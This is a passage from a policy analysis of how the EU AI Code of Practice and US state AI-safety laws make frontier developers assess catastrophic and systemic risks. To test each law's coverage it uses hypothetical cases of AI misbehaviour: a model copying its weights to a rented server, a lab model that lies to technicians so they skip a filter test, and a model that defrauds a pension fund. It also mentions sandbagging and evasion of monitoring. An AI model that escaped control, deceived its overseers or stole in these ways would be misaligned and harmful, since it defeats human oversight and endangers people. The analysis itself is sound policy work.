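SB 1047 would have been somewhat more likely to cover the seizure of power than the crash. Overthrowing a government is a more natural example of harm to public security, so a developer would at least have had to consider the residual clause. The current state laws exclude the seizure because nobody dies and no property is lost. If people died and the group worked in the federal government, the exclusion for lawful federal activity could become an issue, and a developer might have to guess in advance whether a court would find the group's actions lawful.

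#### Escape without injury

In the last case, a model copies itself to a rented server and does nothing there, and its developer deletes the copy two days later. Evading control is on the state laws' list of conduct, but the risk must also pass the severity threshold.

Calling this case "outside" is slightly artificial, because a developer can hardly know that an escape would be harmless without examining what the model might do next. If the developer finds a foreseeable and material risk that an escaped model would kill more than 50 people, it has to assess that risk. It can leave out an escape that it has good reason to think would remain minor.

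The Code has no such threshold for loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess the risk however small the expected harm, although the depth of the assessment may vary with the danger. If a model copied itself and this amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory would have to report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

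The July draft of California's SB 53 treated any unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text requires death or bodily injury for that category. A harmless escape is still reportable if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

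This gap has already mattered in a real case. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. If the model acted without supervision, as the word "rogue" suggests, its conduct was on the list, and the harm was probably too small for the law to apply.

### A chain that crosses categories

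The laboratory case is the hardest to classify because each step looks like a different kind of risk. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens uses a model to schedule its work and rewards the model for finishing experiments on time. When an air filter is due for a test, the model has data suggesting a leak but tells two technicians that the filter has already passed, so they skip the test. A pathogen escapes and 120 people die.

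The number of deaths passes every threshold, and there is a single incident. Under the state definition, everything then depends on whether the model did something on the list:

- The weapons item does not fit. The pathogen is a research sample and not a weapon, and a lie about a filter isn't expert-level help.
- There is no cyberattack.
- The lie might amount to murder if a person told it with complete disregard for the technicians' lives, but a prosecutor would usually charge something less, such as manslaughter, which is not on the list.
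- The model may have evaded its user's control, because it lied to get around a safety check. The developer could answer that the check controlled the air supply and that the laboratory could have switched the model off at any time.

Evasion is the best argument that an assessment is required, and it is strong enough to leave the question uncertain. One listed act anywhere in a chain of events can be enough, because the definition refers to an incident "involving" the listed conduct and does not require that conduct to come last.

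But the act and the deaths must belong to the same incident. Suppose an unsupervised model steals $40 million, and months later a group spends the money on a conventional bombing that kills 70 people. Theft is on the list and the death toll is high enough, but the developer could argue that the theft and the bombing were two incidents. The single-incident rule can therefore separate causally linked events as well as a series of similar ones.

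Under the June RAISE Act, lying about a known leak would probably count as reckless conduct by an unsupervised model. Because the technicians contributed to the accident, the test for harm inflicted by people might also apply, and the developer could then argue that skipping the check was not a "probable consequence" of releasing the model. SB 1047 had no such test, and its item on unsupervised crimes required only that supervision be "limited", so it would cover the case.

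The Code covers the release because its CBRN entry includes accidents. Its manipulation entry probably doesn't apply, since two technicians are not a large population and most people would not call them high-stakes decision-makers. The signatory has to assess the release either way, but whether the manipulation entry applies may greatly affect how well it does so.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a filter leaks in one year out of 100, and the routine test misses one leak in 100. The chance of an undetected leak is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If the model can persuade staff to skip one test in five, they will miss about 21% of leaks, mostly because nobody ran the test. The chance of an undetected leak then rises to about 1 in 480 a year, roughly 21 times as high.

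A team testing the model's knowledge of biology could easily assume that the laboratory's checks work and report the lower figure. A team studying manipulation might find that the model sometimes persuades people to skip routine checks, which sounds minor. The developer could then underestimate the danger even though both teams did their own work properly.

The Code gives a signatory some reason to connect the two findings, because the signatory must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. But its reference to chain reactions only helps determine whether a risk is systemic, and it does not expressly require testing capabilities in combination. SB 53 requires even less in this case, because a developer that does not regard the lie as evasion has no duty to study the model's persuasiveness or the laboratory's filters.

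## Who must assess a risk, and who checks the assessment

A signatory of the EU Code must assess the pathogen release in the laboratory case, but its biologists could do so without examining how the model persuades technicians not to test a filter. A pathway has an effective assessor only if someone with the right knowledge and access is assigned to examine it.

All three texts give the job of assessing risk to the developer first. They differ mainly in who else takes part and in what a regulator can do about a poor assessment.

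### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's chapter requires a signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk between its board, its executives and its operational teams, along with any auditors it has. The chapter also describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- A board committee oversees the whole process.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
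- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and conducts the risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the process is adequate.

The signatory must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Keeping the chief risk officer out of product development is sensible because a head of product has a reason to hope that an assessment finds no problems.

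These roles mostly concern risks that the company has already identified. The chief risk officer's staff, who see the results from every team, are the most likely to notice a risk that the company has missed. In the laboratory case, they could consider the biologists' findings together with evidence that the model persuades people to skip checks.

A signatory must also review its safety framework at least once a year after release, checking whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the signatory has followed it. Only the adequacy check could reveal a missing harm pathway, and the signatory does that check itself.

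California and New York require a developer's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer follows its own processes. Both states let the developer choose those practices and decide who is in charge.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

Under Appendix 3.5, both the signatory's own teams and qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each identified systemic risk. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. It does not forbid the signatory from paying evaluators, so one with many clients would presumably qualify more easily than one that relies on a single developer for its income.

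The signatory must give evaluators adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The appendix suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A signatory may go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is likely to matter most for unusual risks, because an evaluator needs both expertise in the particular danger and experience of testing models. For example, far fewer people know about both blast furnaces and language models than about both hacking and language models.

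The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

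If the company overlooked a pathway in the reference model, it can overlook the same pathway in the new one, and no outside evaluator has to check. A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exception because it usually outperforms its predecessors, so the exception is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions.

Evaluators hired before release work on a particular identified risk, so finding other risks is not their main task. They might still find one, because the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. For example, an evaluator studying biological risks could report seeing the model lie about a filter.

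Evaluators who get access after release have more freedom. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The signatory chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish. It cannot retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators are probably the outsiders most likely to find a pathway the signatory missed, although by then the model is already in use.

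### What the AI Office can demand

The signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. Its report on each model must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also include any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. The AI Office can ask for more samples and the signatory's records of key decisions.

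An official who wonders why a signatory rejected the risk of a power grid failure can therefore ask to see its reasoning. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the office, stronger powers. In the version adopted in 2024:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model's source code.
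- Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk if such an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

None of these articles clearly lets the Commission order a provider to assess an overlooked risk. Article 93 allows the Commission to require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission could still treat the missing assessment as a breach and threaten a fine, or it could do its own evaluation of the model. A letter from the AI Office might be enough, since signatories must take account of its warnings.

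All of this depends on officials noticing the gap. In July 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but thought urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was, they wrote, "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit, which would make the office much more likely to spot a danger before a company reported it.

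### Thresholds that the developer sets

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act lists almost the same subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which makes a vague framework harder to defend. Neither law sets the thresholds.

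This freedom can mean that no one assesses a pathway, even when the definitions plainly include it. Suppose a bank lets a model arrange loans without supervision, and the model obtains $1.2 billion from a pension fund in a single deal by lying about the collateral. Both definitions include "theft by false pretense", so this is a catastrophic risk if it is foreseeable and material.

Suppose a developer's framework has thresholds for weapons, hacking and escape from control, but none for fraud. The developer's staff could run every test in the framework, and outside evaluators could confirm the results, without anyone checking whether the model defrauds people.

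The attorney general could argue that this framework violates the law, because a framework is supposed to cover catastrophic risks and this one leaves out a kind of theft that the definition names. The developer would reply that it is allowed to choose its own thresholds and had no reason to expect such a fraud. The attorney general's reading seems better, at least if the developer knew that customers would use the model for large transactions. But proving that a developer broke a promise in its framework would be much easier than proving that it should have made another one.

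The penalty for breaking a framework therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises modest. Publication gives the company a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But it may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and those redactions could hide the details that an outside critic would need.

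The rules on outside evaluation are weaker here than under the Code. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the summary the developer publishes with a new model must give "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Neither provision clearly requires the developer to use third parties, so it could apparently report that it used none.

Neither law defines independence or guarantees evaluators access to the model, so any evaluators a company uses depend largely on the terms it offers. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

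### The state offices and attorneys general

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has more authority than California's Office of Emergency Services.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer publishes them but does not have to send them to the office | The same, but the office may make a rule requiring developers to send them |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
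| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and share the office's costs |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's | To implement the Act, including by adding reporting and publication requirements |
| Penalties imposed by the office | None | $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it |

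Neither law expressly lets the office reject a framework, test a model or order a developer to assess a particular risk. New York's disclosure statement mainly covers the company's owners, location and contacts, but the office can require other information.

New York's power to make rules could matter more. Its office could plausibly require developers to publish the catastrophic risks they considered and explain why they set no threshold for some. Such a rule would expose the gap in the loan case, and California's office could not adopt one.

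The New York office could not widen the definition of catastrophic risk by rule, so it could not use a rule to make developers assess election manipulation. It is less clear whether the office could ask for information about that danger. The Act allows extra reporting that serves "safety and transparency", but only if it is consistent with the Act's underlying purpose, and the legislature's findings mostly concern catastrophic risk.

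The attorneys general enforce the main duties. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York's Act does not let private parties sue over violations either, so if the developer's framework left out fraud, the pension fund could not sue under the Act for that omission. It would have to base any claim on other law.

An attorney general also needs to hear about the problem. Both state offices can pass on incident reports to other parts of government. New York's office can also pass on summaries of risks from internal use, and it must consider sending both to the attorney general. The reports and summaries are exempt from public records laws, so outside researchers cannot use them to look for gaps.

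California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers on the developer's own staff. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company has broken the Act. They can also report it anonymously inside the company, which must send them monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

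These employees are in a good position to notice that nobody has tested for fraud. A colleague in sales who hears that banks want to use the model for lending has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no comparable provision for these employees or their colleague.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois's annual independent audits could help find missing harm pathways from 2028, depending on what the auditor compares the developer's work with. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a definition of an AI audit as an evaluation of "core claims, expectations, or standards". It adds that audits do not guarantee accountability, because other people must act on the findings.

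An auditor who compared the developer's conduct only with the developer's own framework would pass the loan case, because the developer did every test it had promised. An auditor who also compared the framework with the statute could object that the framework leaves out fraud, since Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's.

An auditor would have no grounds in either kind of audit to object that the developer had ignored election manipulation or the hospital attack directed by people. An Illinois auditor can at most judge whether a framework fully covers the three kinds of conduct in the definition. The legislature has to decide whether those three cover the dangers that matter.

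The scope of an audit depends on how the law defines harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. Its definition of critical harm ended with a residual clause covering other grave harms, so the auditor could have asked what the developer had done about them, whereas an auditor working under Illinois's definition would have no basis for a similar question.

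### The White House Accord

The newest commitments to outside auditing are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The deadlines came in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company must have minimum internal standards for the technical controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

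The accord appears to have no list comparable to the Code's four risks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a commitment to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models. The only specific danger it mentions is a model hacking or gaining access to technical systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) likewise mentions protections against unintended system access. "Capabilities and alignment" could cover almost any danger from a model, so an ambitious company could interpret the commitment broadly, but a company that looked only at hacking could also claim to have kept it.

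An auditor under the accord examines whether the company's own controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the text does not define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The company and its auditor could agree on a narrow scope, and customers could then mistake a favourable report for a judgement on the whole model. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out. Still, the point about scope is sound, because an auditor hired to examine defences against hacking has no reason to report that nobody considered fraud.

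Companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so some auditors may start without a settled standard to audit against. They could use that month to suggest risks that the standards should cover, which might be the most useful thing they do. But if an auditor helps design the controls and then assesses them, Desai's doubt about objectivity applies.

The companies announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that publicly exaggerated what its auditor had examined could still break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. If the board includes experts and can see the companies' assessments, it could raise omissions with all six companies.

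### Who could point out a missing pathway

An engineer who thinks a developer has overlooked a danger can write to the company, but how much that achieves depends on whether anyone has the authority to make the company answer.

Several parties can alert a company that has signed the EU Code to a danger. A researcher with access to the released model can publish the finding, and the company must consider what it learns from monitoring after release. The AI Office or its scientific panel can also send a warning, which the company must take into account. The company may still conclude that the danger does not qualify as a systemic risk. If the AI Office disagrees, it can investigate the danger itself, with access to the model.

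In California, an employee working on these risks can go to the attorney general, who can sue if a framework leaves out something in the definition. The Office of Emergency Services can pass on incident reports, but the Act does not let it demand an explanation from the developer. New York's office could make a rule requiring explanations, and the state's attorney general can also sue. From 2028, a developer in Illinois may learn of the omission from its auditor, if the audit covers whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company complies with it.

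Under the White House Accord, the auditor or the board committee could flag the danger if the company has given them a broad enough mandate.

Every route under the three state laws covers only risks that meet the law's definition. If the engineer were worried about the manipulation of a national election, an auditor or official might well agree that the risk was serious, but no one could use these laws to make the developer assess it.

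## Whether developers assess risks that no list names

The EU Code is supposed to address unlisted risks better than the state laws do, because its signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. If that requirement works, at least one company should by now have identified a fifth risk and published a way to test for it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed the Code's safety chapter, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and xAI published between April and June 2026 list no risk beyond the Code's four, and neither does Anthropic's July summary of its own framework.

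### Five companies' frameworks

A company can use one document for both the Code and SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code (OpenAI, 2026). xAI (2026) published a new framework on 30 June that takes its main terms from the Code.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the latest version of a policy that predates both laws. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and summarises both on its transparency page. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

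| Company | Domains it formally assesses | Harmful manipulation | Thresholds for a risk outside the Code's four | Stated process for finding new risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | In the compliance framework, but not among the voluntary policy's thresholds | None mentioned | Research on emerging risks and regular updates |
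| OpenAI | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Included, without tiers | None | Internal research, with advice from outside experts and governments |
| Google | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Included, with an "exploratory" threshold | None | A continuing search for other domains |
| xAI | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Included, without tiers or a section of its own | None | A continuing search; it "may" assess other risks |
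| Meta | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Not included | None mentioned | Work on other domains outside the framework |

Google has thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research. The Code's drafters had moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of control by December 2024, so Google is dividing up the same four risks differently rather than adding a fifth.

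OpenAI's document shows how a company can combine the two laws without going beyond either. Its definition of systemic risk uses California's severity threshold but omits the three kinds of conduct, so on its own it would cover the power grid error that kills 60 people. But OpenAI then lists the four categories that the definition "currently addresses", and an accidental error like that one fits none of them.

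OpenAI put California's four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) under loss of control. The tiers for that category measure how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people or avoid monitoring, but not whether it would commit fraud. If a model cheated a pension fund, as in the earlier example, its conduct would therefore fall under a listed category, but no tier is designed to detect that danger.

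#### How the companies describe their search

Google writes that it keeps looking for "other risk domains where significant or severe risks may arise". xAI's framework, published about ten weeks later, contains nearly the same sentence. Both companies may be looking for such risks, but the sentence is weak evidence that either is, because one company can copy it from another.

A list of the risks a developer considered and rejected would be much better evidence. Google, OpenAI and xAI name no risk domain that they considered and left out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. In it, an imaginary developer promises to list in its model cards (the reports published with each model) the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding them. METR also advises defining tiers for every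 selected risk, "not just the four key risks". METR presents the template as an example, not a recommendation, but it shows that a company could publish this information without revealing anything dangerous.

OpenAI's voluntary policy has a more specific process. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced "research categories" for capabilities that the company wants to understand better before deciding whether to track them formally. The first included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These additions are useful but fall within the Code's four risks.

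### What the law seems to have changed

Much of the frameworks' content predates the laws. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and Google its first in May 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of American and international rules, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. SB 53 therefore mostly made companies publish and follow the kind of document leading developers already had.

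Harmful manipulation is a better test of whether the law made a difference, because the Code names it and the state laws do not. The four signatories in the table include it, and Meta does not. Five companies are too few to prove much, but the history of their documents also suggests that the law had an effect.

The change is clearest at xAI. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written for SB 53 and published on 31 December, covered two major risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI listed four risk domains, including manipulation, and cited the Code as their source in footnotes.

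In April 2025, OpenAI revised its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracked. Manipulation returned in the company's compliance document of May 2026, apparently because of the law. OpenAI still keeps the two documents separate.

The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its compliance framework also covers manipulation and cyber offence. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, its summary did not mention manipulation, but the July 2026 summary does. Anthropic may have added the risk in between, or it may have left manipulation out of the announcement, which was about a California law that doesn't require developers to cover it.

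Google is a less clear case. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code's final text came out. The drafts had named manipulation since November 2024, so Google had time to prepare for the rule, but it could also have decided to add manipulation based on its own research.

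So the Code's list probably led several companies to include a danger that they would otherwise have left out of their formal assessments. This is evidence for a longer list, but it doesn't show that the duty to search for unlisted risks works, because the Code names this danger.

#### A named risk with few tests

Developers can assess a risk thinly even when the assessment is compulsory. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks it names, but OpenAI's public document has a heading for manipulation tiers with no tiers under it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation.

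OpenAI says that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This is reasonable, since the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on who sees it and how widely it spreads. But the Code makes no exception for named risks that are better handled after release.

xAI names manipulation among its domains and then describes its approach to the other three. It refers to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not publish any.

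Google has done more. In March, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2026), described a study that measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used no AI, and the other two talked to models under "explicit" or "non-explicit" steering. The researchers then measured the participants' attitudes and behaviour again to learn how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Google's threshold is still provisional and covers only people who misuse a model. Google would have to treat the danger in the laboratory case, where the model itself misled the technicians, as misalignment.

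Part of the difficulty is scientific. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) described cybersecurity testing as "quite mature" but the evaluation of manipulation as still in its early stages. A risk that no list names probably has even fewer tests, unless researchers have worked on it for other reasons.

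Thresholds matter because they tell a company when it has to make a decision. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, a then-unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities as its voluntary policy defines them. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the same model had been unusually good at manipulating voters, OpenAI's staff might well have raised the alarm, but they would have had no published threshold to compare that ability with.

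### Unlisted harms that companies study anyway

The frameworks omit much of the companies' safety work. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, and outside experts help it test whether its models will help with activities its usage policy prohibits, such as fraud or inciting violence. Google says its framework complements other practices that address other risks. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models would cover emotional reliance on a chatbot and mental health emergencies.

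The Code's examples of further risks include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and public mental health, so some dangers are examined even though the law does not name them.

These assessments differ from the Code's mandatory systemic risk assessments, which can oblige a company to hold back a model. Anthropic mentions no thresholds for discrimination or child safety on its transparency page. Bad test results might well lead it to retrain a model, but it has not published a level of discrimination at which it would refuse to release one.

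The Code also doesn't seem to have prompted this work. Anthropic describes its wider research on a page about its voluntary commitments, and the commitment it cites there comes from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI's announcement came two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a growing number of such claims against OpenAI, Google and others. Lawsuits and bad publicity can evidently make a company look at a new danger, but usually only after somebody has been hurt, whereas the duty to identify further risks is meant to make companies look earlier.

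These harms have no thresholds, and a shortage of tests doesn't explain why. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations on subjects such as social bias and toxic content. Many such tests are narrow or unreliable, partly because language models wrote some of the questions, but far more exist for bias than for manipulation.

The Code's filter is a more likely explanation, since a signatory can argue that discrimination is not specific to frontier capabilities and deal with it elsewhere. Nobody outside the company and the AI Office can tell whether a signatory reasoned this way or considered only the four named risks.

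Accidents receive less attention than either. Neither OpenAI nor xAI has a domain for harm caused by a model's ordinary mistakes, and none of Google's four domains covers it. OpenAI's CBRN entry mentions accidents, but only those involving CBRN materials. The published domains therefore do not cover dangers such as the steelworks explosion and the grid failure, which developers should find through the Code's search. xAI acknowledges the underlying problem when it writes that it is hard to anticipate all the ways the public might use a model.

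### Independent reviews

Outside reviewers have scored the frameworks low, but the scores are only weak evidence about how developers handle unlisted risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

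The researchers adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected. The totals also combine many criteria, so a company could lose most of its marks for vague thresholds or weak governance and still have a decent process for finding new risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and added survey answers from the five that replied. It organised this material under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies on the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator.

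| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | No |
| xAI | D- | D | Yes |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes |

The other three companies are Chinese, and none got higher than a D- in either domain. The safety frameworks grade covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.

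Signing the Code was not enough to produce a good public process, since xAI and Mistral signed it and did no better than Meta, which did not sign. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because the panel's evidence ended four weeks before the company published its new framework. Future of Life Institute advised Mistral, a French company, to publish a full safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, and Mistral was not among them. Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see.

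Microsoft is on METR's list and has signed the Code, but the institute did not grade it. In February 2025, before the Code was finished, Microsoft published a framework that covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Like most of the early voluntary policies, it left out manipulation.

A 2025 review cited by CSET found that fewer than half of the firms it covered described substantive testing for capabilities linked to familiar large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Companies still building those tests had an understandable reason to put off looking for other dangers, but the law does not allow signatories to wait.

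*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points to another weakness. Google says that it may involve outside parties, but not when it will do so, what they will do or what information they will get. The reviewer liked other changes, including new thresholds that apply before a risk becomes severe. Those thresholds make Google examine its existing risk domains sooner, whereas outsiders with a clear role might notice a domain that Google had missed.

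### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Code is too new to have much of a record, but an older EU law has a similar structure. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "any systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. It then names four groups of risks that they must include:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
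- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition, analysed them in March 2025. It complained that the companies had concentrated on harmful material posted by users and paid too little attention to risks from the design of their own services, such as algorithms that recommend videos. The coalition's members campaign for stricter regulation, but the pattern they described is plausible. Platforms had been removing illegal posts for years and had staff and statistics for it, whereas examining their own design might have meant changing a profitable product.

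The Commission's cases show similar problems. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks because TikTok had not assessed beforehand whether the rewards might be addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace, had based its risk assessment on general industry information rather than on its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases had found unsafe baby toys and small electronics.

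Both cases concerned harms that the Act names, so they don't show that platforms can find unlisted ones. They show that a company under a broad duty may skip the assessment, as TikTok did before launching a product, or write one too general to be useful, as Temu did. A signatory of the Code could make Temu's mistake by writing a paragraph about "risks to critical infrastructure" without asking which power companies use its model.

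The comparison is imperfect because the four groups in Article 34 cover almost any harm from a platform, while the Code's four named risks are much narrower. The Code's five broad types of risk are a closer match, since in both cases a company has to identify a particular danger under a heading such as "public health".

In some respects the platforms had stronger reasons to search properly for risks than developers have under the Code. Their duty is compulsory, independent auditors check their compliance every year, and they must publish their assessments, although they may remove confidential information. They also don't have to consider whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities. If broad headings produced thin assessments under those conditions, developers probably need at least as much pressure from the regulator to search properly under the Code.

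On the other hand, the Code gives much more detailed instructions, including a list of 37 possible sources of risk. Officials can also question each frontier developer closely because there are few of them. TikTok's quick retreat suggests that a regulator's questions can have more effect than the wording of the duty.

### What confidential assessments might contain

The companies could reply that outsiders are judging them by summaries. OpenAI says its public framework is a summary of the one it keeps under the Code, and the full version could contain manipulation tiers, a fifth risk or a long list of risks OpenAI considered and rejected. As CSET noted, signatories have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem with its grades, because outsiders often cannot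 tell from public evidence whether a company has poor practices or is merely secretive.

OpenAI also has a legal reason not to name such risks in its public framework, which doubles as its framework under SB 53. Adding a domain for power grid failures might create a promise that California's attorney general could try to enforce, even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such failures. A cautious lawyer would suggest assessing them under another heading. Using one document for both laws may therefore make OpenAI's search for risks under the EU Code look narrower than it is.

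Still, secrecy doesn't explain everything in the documents. OpenAI openly describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, so the limitation is in the work itself, not in the summary of it. It would also be odd for the company to list the four categories that a definition "currently addresses" if it was formally assessing a fifth. A company that had found a new systemic risk would also have some reason to publicise it, since other developers' models would probably pose the same risk.

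OpenAI, Google and xAI all published their current frameworks before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. A company that expected no penalty might have put off the most open-ended part of the work, assessing risks that no list names, so later versions could differ.

Readers can't tell from the public record how many candidate risks a signatory wrote down, which ones it rejected, or whether it rejected them for good reasons. They also can't tell whether the companies that study discrimination or mental health ever considered treating either as a systemic risk. The AI Office can find out from the companies' reports and records. It could publish how many candidates signatories considered and how many passed the filter, without naming a company or revealing how any model works. If every signatory had considered dozens of risks and rejected all but four, the filter would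 need review. If most had considered only four, they would not be doing the search that the Code requires.

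## How each text takes in a newly discovered danger

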